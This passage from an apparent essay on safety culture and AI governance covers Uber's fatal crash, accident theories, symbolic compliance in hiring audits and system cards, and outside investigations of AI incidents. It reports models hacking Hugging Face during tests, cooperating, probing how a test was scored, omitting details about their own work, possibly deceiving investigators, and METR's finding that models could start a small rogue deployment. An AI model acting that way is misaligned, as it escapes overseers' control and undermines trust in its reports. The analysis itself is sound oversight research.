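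Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars interfered with each other. According to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*, the car avoided the crash in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Until autumn 2017, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then cut this to one, which let it run more cars. A new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person, but the second employee had also been able to spot hazards that the first missed.

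Uber had cameras pointed at its operators and could have caught the phone use earlier. Managers rarely checked the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban. Its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle, but it retrained nine of the 18 instead. There may have been good reasons for these exceptions, but they also weaken the rule.

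The group employed more than 1,000 people and had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager working only on safety. The head of operations was also responsible for safety, although running as many tests as possible can conflict with deciding whether they are safe.

Most of these decisions had a plausible reason individually, but all of them relied on the operator. A rough calculation shows their combined effect. If an operator looks away 10% of the time, nobody is watching in 10% of the cases where the software misses a hazard. A second operator who looked away just as often, but independently, would cut that to 1%. If Volvo's system also prevented 85% of the remaining crashes, as it did in simulations of this crash, 0.15% would be left. Removing both protections makes an unguarded hazard about 67 times as likely. In practice, two operators might distract each other, although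 a colleague's presence would also make it harder to watch television.

### What the Board concluded and what Uber changed

The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risk poorly, overseeing operators weakly and failing to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. It called all three failures a consequence of Uber's "inadequate safety culture", by which it meant the values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation manages safety.

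Some critics thought this put the blame in the wrong place. Visual Expert, a human-factors site, objects that the Board acknowledged the company's failings but left them out of the probable cause. The Board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which a company can plan for. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the organisation's decisions.

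The case only partly matches Vaughan's idea. The leniency over phones and the unwatched footage look like normalisation, since months of testing without a death would have made both seem harmless. But the investigators did not find a series of reviews in which Uber noticed a growing danger and accepted it. Uber had no safety plan, so it had hardly any standard to drift away from, whereas NASA had plenty of procedures and followed them.

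Uber was still testing the car when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who had never agreed to take part in the test, so a release gate before the car went on sale would have come too late. Arizona did not review the safety of companies' plans before they tested on its roads, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary. When a test can hurt outsiders, the gate has to come before the test. OpenAI's hacking tests also hurt outsiders when its models reached Hugging Face.

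Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and restarted them in December 2018, after an internal and an external review. It again put two people in each car, and it monitored their attention in real time. The software now kept its record of an object's movement when it reclassified the object, allowed for jaywalking, and braked hard without the one-second delay. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because engineers had changed a frequency to stop the radars interfering with each other. Uber also limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour.

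In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. This is weak evidence of general safety, since the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent. The removal of the braking delay may be more informative. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without it, at least at low speed, so the problem that had justified the delay may have been fixable from the start.

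The Board said the changes in oversight and Uber's plan for a safety management system only began to address the problem. Such a system includes a safety policy, risk assessment, checks that the controls work, and safety training and communication. Uber agreed to sell the group in December 2020, so there was little time to see whether the group's habits had changed along with its procedures.

### Can an organisation build a safety culture?

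Researchers disagree about how much an organisation can achieve by changing its habits. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. Their research became high-reliability theory, which holds that an organisation can run hazardous systems safely for long periods if its people have the right habits.

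Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe listed five such habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). People treat small failures as signs of larger ones. They distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work, and practise recovering from mistakes. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank. In one well-known example, a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the planes already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the sailor the next day.

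Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that two properties make some accidents unavoidable. A system is complex, in Perrow's sense, if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. He called such accidents normal because they result from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

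He also thought no organisation could manage such a system well, because complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. The Berkeley researchers replied that carrier crews do both, by following the chain of command in quiet periods and deferring to expertise in busy ones.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He had expected the excellent safety record to support high-reliability theory, but he found many near misses, some of them caused by safety measures. In 1968, for instance, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near a radar station in Greenland. The bomber was monitoring the station so that a loss of contact with it would not be mistaken for a Soviet attack.

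Neither theory is easy to refute. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. Perrow did not say how soon an accident should happen, so thirty years without one do not contradict him. The theories are also partly compatible, since careful staff could make accidents rarer without making them impossible.

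### What each theory predicts for AI

If high-reliability theory is right, AI laboratories that adopt these habits should have fewer serious incidents than similar laboratories that don't. Reported near misses might rise at first, because staff would be looking for them.

Perrow's theory predicts that combinations of events nobody thought to test will cause serious incidents even at careful laboratories. New monitoring software would catch some problems and create others. The best remedy would be to loosen the coupling, for example by cutting systems off from the internet or making them wait for a person's approval, and to leave some systems unbuilt. How far the theory applies depends on the product. A chatbot that drafts a letter for someone to read is loosely coupled, whereas a large group of agents working on a network overnight is much closer to Perrow's reactor.

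The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both views. Models in separate tests found a way to cooperate, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind, but staff also missed several warnings that they might have caught with better habits.

AI laboratories may find these habits harder to acquire than the navy did. Carriers have launched and landed aircraft for decades, so crews can learn what normal operations look like. AI laboratories change their systems every few months, and their staff change quickly too. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, wrote that he was one of its longest-serving employees. Few of his colleagues could have remembered what the company considered unacceptable four years earlier.

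### Robinson's argument

Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, had helped to draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. He explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes at length. He argues that OpenAI has thrived on trial and error, but that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. He concludes that AI companies should take as much care as nuclear plants and airports do, by planning slowly and adding several backups, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

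He isn't a programmer or data scientist, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out, so he is a better witness to the company's habits than to the technical risks. Readers can examine most of the argument without relying on his word.

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. The main argument for it is that real use reveals things that tests cannot. Amsterdam's welfare model seemed fair after its developers had corrected it, and only a pilot with new applicants showed that the bias had reversed. OpenAI's automated tests of the flattering GPT-4o update looked good, but within days of release the company saw how bad the problem was. A company that kept its systems in the laboratory for years might then release a far more powerful one with no experience of how people use such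 systems. OpenAI has also argued that gradual release gives the public and governments time to adapt.

Robinson's first premise, that trial and error guarantees failures, is true but applies to any imperfect method. With a 5% chance of a serious failure at each launch, 12 launches have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Better testing might cut the chance per launch to 1% and the chance over 12 launches to 11%, but the risk would still add up over time. Nuclear power and aviation also learn from failures. US regulators changed the training of reactor operators after Three Mile Island, and airlines collect reports of near misses. These industries try to learn from small failures and stop them from growing. Amsterdam did much the same by running a limited pilot, which suggests that real use can be combined with great care.

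The second premise, that failures grow with capability, leaves out how much a system is allowed to do. Uber's software could not reliably tell a pedestrian from a bicycle, but it killed someone because Uber had let it drive a car. A much more capable chatbot with no access to other systems might do less damage. More capable models may also fail less often, but total harm would still rise by half if each new model failed half as often and each failure did three times the harm.

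Recent events mostly support Robinson here. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in about a day. By contrast, The News International reports that the company has notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, and Bot Mutiny reports that searching its records for such activity costs OpenAI over $500,000 a day. Some of those notifications may concern trivial events, and a few incidents don't establish a trend. Still, limiting a model's access protects less once the model can get round the limits.

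The premise matters most for irreversible failures, because trial and error requires a chance to try again. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese report on the essay, Robinson cites Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. Christiano had written that there was a real risk of humans catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near future. Someone who thinks that risk is negligible can accept both of Robinson's premises and still prefer iterative deployment for most products.

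It is also unclear how far AI companies could copy nuclear plants. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson as writing that AI companies don't know how to take such care, "but other people do". Those people know how to plan, build in backups and check one another's work, and he says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with that kind of experience. But reactor engineers can also calculate how a reactor will behave, and Robinson himself says the industry has only coarse measures of whether AI matches human values, so he also wants new science before companies build much stronger systems. Perrow would also have objected, since nuclear plants were his leading example of a system that will fail despite everyone's care.

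OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had just refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra and had paused its most advanced training, so it does not always launch first and fix problems later. Pusateri also listed better security for research and testing, more work with outside evaluators and faster monitoring. But many of these improvements followed the Hugging Face attack, and Robinson criticises the approach of improving safeguards after a failure.

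The attack also took place during internal testing, so OpenAI can't defend it by arguing that real users reveal hidden faults. Like Uber's test in Tempe, it created risks for outsiders who had not agreed to take part and gained nothing from it. The statement doesn't address Robinson's complaint that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider larger changes. He concluded that much of the incentive to take more care would have to come from outside the company.

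## Procedures that exist only on paper

Symbolic compliance means having a procedure on paper that does not change what an organisation tests or releases. It doesn't require a gradual drift from a standard, as normalisation of deviance does, because the procedure may never have had any effect. Uber banned phones in its test cars, but managers rarely checked whether operators obeyed, so the ban protected people much less than it could have.

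### Why organisations adopt procedures they don't use

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the offices, plans and procedures that society considers proper because doing so brings them money and trust, whether or not the procedures help with the work. The procedures often get in the way, so organisations keep them separate from daily activity, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In one of their examples, a school makes sure that its teachers have the right certificates but rarely inspects their lessons, where it might find that practice doesn't match the paperwork.

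Procedures can exist only on paper without anyone being dishonest. The people who write a company's AI policy may believe in it fully, while engineers who have never read it keep working as before.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a related criticism of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't examine an activity directly, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. An auditor might confirm that hospital staff completed an approval form for each AI tool, but not learn whether any of the tools work. Power thought audits could fail because an organisation may produce paperwork for the auditors and leave the real work unchanged, or because it may reshape the real work around whatever auditors can check. A testing team does the latter if it stops watching nurses use an alert because a benchmark score is easier to file.

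One way to detect symbolic compliance is to ask whether the procedure has ever changed a test plan, a system or a date, which is a wider version of the bank regulators' 2011 test. Suppose one system in ten has a fault that a genuine review would catch. The chance that 50 genuine reviews would all find nothing is then only about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), so if a company's last 50 reviews changed nothing, its procedure probably exists only on paper. Five genuine reviews would all find nothing 59% of the time, so five reviews without a change are too few to support a conclusion.

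The test can make a strict review look as if it exists only on paper, because developers who expect a strict review may fix faults beforehand. An investigator can check for this by asking developers what they changed in the weeks before the review.

### New York's bias audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021. Since July 2023, the law has required any employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

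The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and relies on publicity and other discrimination laws to discourage employers from using biased tools.

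Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the supermarket chain with the ranking program were in New York, it could argue that its recruiters make the decisions, even though they open only the first forty applications. A rival using the same program might conclude that it needed an audit.

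For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about the tool. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

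The 95% of employers without a visible audit did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell a breach from an exemption. An employer without a visible audit may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. It would be 100% if only 18 did, but 9% if 200 did. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

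Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The students searched only months after the law took effect and covered mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other industries may differ.

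An employer with a bad result has a financial reason not to publish it. Suppose publishing would create a 5% chance of a $5 million discrimination claim, an expected cost of $250,000. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year. If an employer that doesn't publish has a 1% chance of paying the maximum, its expected cost is about $5,500. The city would have to catch nearly half of these employers before publishing became cheaper.

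### What the published audits leave out

A published audit may also reveal little. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many lacked information about applicants' sex or race, and some used test data instead of real hiring records.

Missing demographic data can hide a large difference in selection rates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women are selected, an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants didn't state their sex, and 40 of them were selected. If this group had 60 women, of whom 15 were selected, and 40 men, of whom 25 were selected, the true rates are 37.5% for women and about 54% for men, a ratio of 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a breach of the four-fifths rule, though nobody can tell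 from the audits how often it does.

Employers sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the record of earlier results. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules also don't settle what access the auditor should have to the tool, what evidence to collect, or whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An auditor could therefore do everything the law requires and still miss how recruiters use the tool, for example if they never scroll past the fortieth name.

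### What the city did about it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had mostly waited for complaints. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, it invites people to report employers that skipped the audit, the summary or the notices. But a rejected applicant who never received a notice has little reason to suspect that the employer used a tool.

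In June 2025 the commissioner told the city council that her department had not received many complaints. She said it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the work when the law passed, and took an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review calling the department's enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department, so the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17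 possible problems in the same audits.

The department had a written procedure for these checks, the Enforcement Workbook, and could have consulted the city's technology office. According to the comptroller, it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. This is a clearer case of symbolic compliance than the employers' silence, because the auditors could see both the procedure and the decisions staff made without it.

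The department accepted most of the recommendations, agreeing to route complaints properly, train staff, write down how to handle cases and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Sam Levine became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine wants to emphasise enforcing existing laws. More staff make enforcement possible, but audits that the department forces employers to publish or redo will be better evidence that it is happening.

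City & State (2026) reports that a state audit in August criticised a city government for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The record may mean that agencies are reporting more honestly, or just that they are using more AI.

### Meta's automated reviews

In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the risks that new features pose to privacy and society. Staff had previously done most of these reviews. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements.

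Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still assess new and complicated issues, and that the change would speed up decisions. The documents NPR saw suggested a wider plan, because Meta was considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. A former Meta director told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy.

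An automated review is more than symbolic if it changes the system, for example by holding back a feature until the team stops collecting people's locations. The software also applies the same rule to every team, while a tired employee with thirty reviews to finish may do worse. But it depends on the team's answers. If nobody on the team has realised that teenagers will use a feature, they will answer the question about teenagers wrongly, and the software may approve the feature at once. A human reviewer who has seen similar features might question that answer.

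Meta could measure how often the software misses serious risks by having people review a random sample of features from scratch, without seeing the automated decision. If they reviewed 300 approved features and found no serious risk that the software had missed, the true rate would probably be below 1%. A sample chosen by the product teams would reveal much less.

### The chatbot rules that passed review

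Human review can also fail badly. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published details of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

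Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages about romantic conversations with children and said they were mistakes that contradicted its policies.

The review took place, people in relevant jobs carried it out, and staff used the rules they approved, so this was not symbolic compliance. The procedure would pass the test of having changed something, but the reviewers approved the wrong thing. Either the passages contradicted Meta's policies and several departments signed the document without noticing or without objecting, or the policies were wrong too.

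Reuters did not establish how the reviewers worked. Perhaps few of them read all 200 pages, or perhaps the rules focused their attention on the line between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. A reviewer comparing two flirtatious replies to a child may never ask why a chatbot should flirt with a child at all.

A company can fix a procedure that exists only on paper by enforcing it, for instance by blocking releases until someone has completed it, but a bad standard needs a different remedy. Enforcing Meta's rules more strictly would have done more harm, because staff would have applied them more consistently. Another approval from the same departments might not have helped either, since colleagues can share a blind spot. A child-protection specialist with the power to reject the rules would have been more useful.

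### Late and missing system cards

System cards are easier to check than hiring audits, because major model releases are public and anyone can see whether a card came with them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, OpenAI and other developers promised to publish safety information of this kind. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still came out without cards the following spring. Obsolete cites a Fortune report that releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without one broke promises Google had made in Seoul and to the White House. Google published a short card about three weeks after releasing the model.

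OpenAI's reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1, that it was not a frontier model, resembles the New York employers' claims of exemption. In both cases, the organisation decides for itself whether a rule applies. But outsiders could at least challenge OpenAI's reasoning, because they could use GPT-4.1 and compare it with models that had cards, while job applicants can't test a hiring program this way.

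Even when a card is published late, the people who approved the release may have seen every result in a private document. But customers who adopted the model on the first day did so without that information, and outside researchers could not point out a missing test while there was still time to run it. To find out whether the card was part of the decision, an investigator would ask for the draft from the day of approval.

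By late 2026, companies were publishing cards more regularly with major launches, and California now requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. Some cards include unflattering results, such as the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra left things out when describing its own work. A company that only wanted to look careful might not have published such results.

Published test results still come with few details about how the tests were run. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues compared cases in which both a developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, and the developers supplied none. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for. The researchers drew on shared databases, which may lack details that developers published elsewhere. Even so, a reader may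 be unable to check any of the scores on a card.

### When principles become routine

Some organisations do turn written principles into regular work. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies of public bodies to find out why the same measure succeeds in one place and fails in another. The studies described 75 measures, including audits, training, ethics boards and workshops with citizens.

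Audits led to real improvements in public bodies that had clear rules and enough skilled staff. In a more fragmented organisation, audits made its work more visible to outsiders without making anyone answerable for it. Impact assessments, in which staff describe a system's likely harms, often improved openness and privacy during design. These gains faded once the system was in use, because organisations came to value completing the document over acting on it.

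The timing and power of a measure also mattered. Finland's AuroraAI programme, which aimed to connect public services, had an ethics board with members from different fields that supported the use of anonymous data. But the programme set up the board late, which limited its influence. In another case, experts checked an employment service's system every three months, and its fairness improved. Training helped some staff to interpret a system's output, but it made others rely on the system more and question it less.

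Nine of the 21 studies came from Scandinavia, and most described only one or a few organisations. The studies also seldom reported why a measure had failed, so the label "symbolic" is often the reviewers' interpretation. Their explanation still fits New York, where the department had a workbook but lacked expertise and extra resources.

A further difficulty in large companies is that head office may write the principles while someone else builds the systems. Researchers from Stanford University and the luxury-goods company LVMH studied a multinational with more than 50 largely independent businesses (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, 2025). The multinational's charter on explainability, fairness and privacy formally applied to every business, but each had to work out for itself how to comply. In 2024,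 head office was still developing a way to check whether they were complying.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues interviewed staff and read documents about systems such as product recommendations and sales forecasts. They found that businesses interpreted the charter differently and that responsibility for overseeing risks was inconsistent. Some variation is sensible, because fairness in a sales forecast differs from fairness in a program that chooses which customers see an offer. But if each business also decides whether it has complied, head office can't tell a sensible adaptation from neglect.

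The researchers recommend minimum standards for the whole group, a central advisory team, and local freedom over how to meet the standards. They do not show that this works better, and since the company chose which systems they examined, they may not have seen its worst ones. Their proposal also seems to need a central check on results. For example, head office could pick ten systems a year and ask each business for one test it ran because of the charter and one change it made afterwards. If a business could name neither, its charter would probably exist only on paper.

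### What a document can still do

A written procedure that has changed nothing yet can still be useful, because writing things down exposes gaps. The comptroller's staff could find 17 possible problems in New York only because employers had posted their audits. The staff also criticised the department for ignoring its workbook, which they could not have done if the department had never had one.

Documents also give investigators evidence. If Meta's staff had passed on its chatbot rules by word of mouth, the company might have kept them for years, because Reuters would have had no text to ask about. The Robodebt inquiry used lawyers' written advice from 2014 to help establish what officials knew. Uber enforced its ban on phones weakly, but crash investigators could still judge the company's leniency against it.

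Outsiders can hold a company to what it has published. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler noticed that the company had dropped a written promise to test versions of its models specially trained to be better at risky subjects such as bioengineering. According to Obsolete, Adler welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

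An unenforced rule may still change behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools because of the law, although nobody was enforcing it. One employer that answered the Cornell researchers said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, since human recruiters can be biased too and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

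Despite these benefits, documentation puts the organisations that do the most of it at a disadvantage. An employer that publishes an audit with poor results gives evidence to people who might sue it, and a competitor can avoid this by publishing nothing. If only conscientious organisations document their work, the public will learn mostly about their faults, and they may start to document less.

Rules can reduce this disadvantage by making a missing audit as visible as a bad result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central register of audits, a standard format, and a requirement to preserve old versions. New York could go further by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. If the supermarket chain filed no audit, it would have to state in writing that its ranking doesn't decide who gets an interview, and an inspector could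 compare that statement with the forty applications its recruiters open.

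## Outside assessors and the terms of their access

In a third-party assessment, an outside body examines a system or a company's practices. Outside assessors may question assumptions that the company's staff take for granted, as the University of Michigan researchers did when they tested Epic's sepsis alert. An outside assessment may also persuade customers or regulators who have reason to doubt the company's own account.

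Even preparing records for an outside assessor can reveal problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. While gathering transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for the evaluation non-profit METR, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident.

Outside assessors usually rely on the company for their evidence. The value of their assessment depends on who chooses and pays them, what they may see and for how long, which questions are out of scope, and who controls publication. One bad term can cancel out several good ones. For example, a thorough bias audit did not help job applicants in New York if the employer declined to publish it.

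### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. They describe the terms of their access in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| Term | What the investigators had |
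|---|---|
| Payment | None, but OpenAI gave them free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, worth about $400,000 |
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, the contents of the models' main message board, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about the models and their behaviour between 26 June and 13 July |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms |

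OpenAI chose the period under investigation, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. It also proposed one of the seven questions, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. None of the questions was about managers' decisions. Staff decided to let the test run on 27 June and to restart it on 7 July, both within the agreed period, but the investigators had no remit to examine either decision. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies.

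Longer access gave the investigators more transcripts, and more reason to trust the collection, than they would have had after the two days OpenAI originally planned. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for contact with the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which a model had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the models behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

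Six days was still too short to read everything, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although it was one of the two models in the incident. They caught it making errors and judging the models in the transcripts too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had deceived them. A model from another developer might have been safer. The investigators also could not question the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use that model either.

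The investigators stated in their report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. METR (2025) gave readers slightly more help in an earlier review. It assessed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and published its opinion that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance.

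### The comparison with air crashes

In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, some commenters thought these terms were much too restrictive. One objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Another argued that the investigators' future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted companies to give outsiders the kind of access the NTSB has after a transport accident. A third pointed out that OpenAI had at least invited the team back twice.

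Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a similar body for AI. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident, and that everyone known to have examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. Their proposed agency could compel companies to produce documents and testimony. To protect developers, it could open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, and would have to limit each investigation to the incident in question.

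The NTSB used such powers in its investigation of Uber, which lasted about 20 months and covered the company's management of its tests as well as the car's software. An equivalent investigation of OpenAI could establish who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person knew.

In OpenAI's defence, Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that the law did not require the company to publish so much detail, and that letting outsiders in was a further voluntary step. If OpenAI had faced a choice between NTSB-style access and no access, it might well have chosen none, and the public would have learned less. The investigators found that most of the models attacked Hugging Face to find out how the test was scored, not mainly to steal answers, as was commonly believed.

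A limited investigation is therefore better than none, provided it doesn't replace a fuller one. So far it doesn't seem to have. Arnold and Llerena used its findings to argue for a federal agency. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and planned a subcommittee investigation.

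Legal powers can also make people less candid when their answers could help someone sue their employer. US law reduces this problem for transport accidents by barring the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An AI investigator would probably need similar protection.

### Looking for the cause

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published proposals for much deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises them. Developers would log every incident in which a model acted against people's intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents.

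Investigators would first examine which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the models deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators would then look for the cause in the models' training and assess whether the developer's remedies would address it.

To answer these questions, investigators would have to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also use ablation, which means removing part of the training data and seeing whether a model trained without it still misbehaves. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

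The six-day investigation was of the narrower kind. It covered much of what happened, but not how training had produced the behaviour or whether the models would have gone further. Anthropic has since offered METR better terms for investigating Anthropic's own four incidents. The extendable eight-week agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information. Without that permission, staff may fear for their jobs, as OpenAI's dispute with Korbak over his contact with METR suggests. As of early November, METR's list of publications did not include a result from the Anthropic investigation.

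Outside assessors may be unable to explain a model's behaviour even with more access. Anthropic has all its own training data, but it couldn't find a single root cause for one model's habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

### How METR made the Frontier Risk Report

Outside assessors can help prevent an incident only if they have access before it happens. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the models they were using internally, whether or not they planned to release them. METR asked whether those models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the models plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down.

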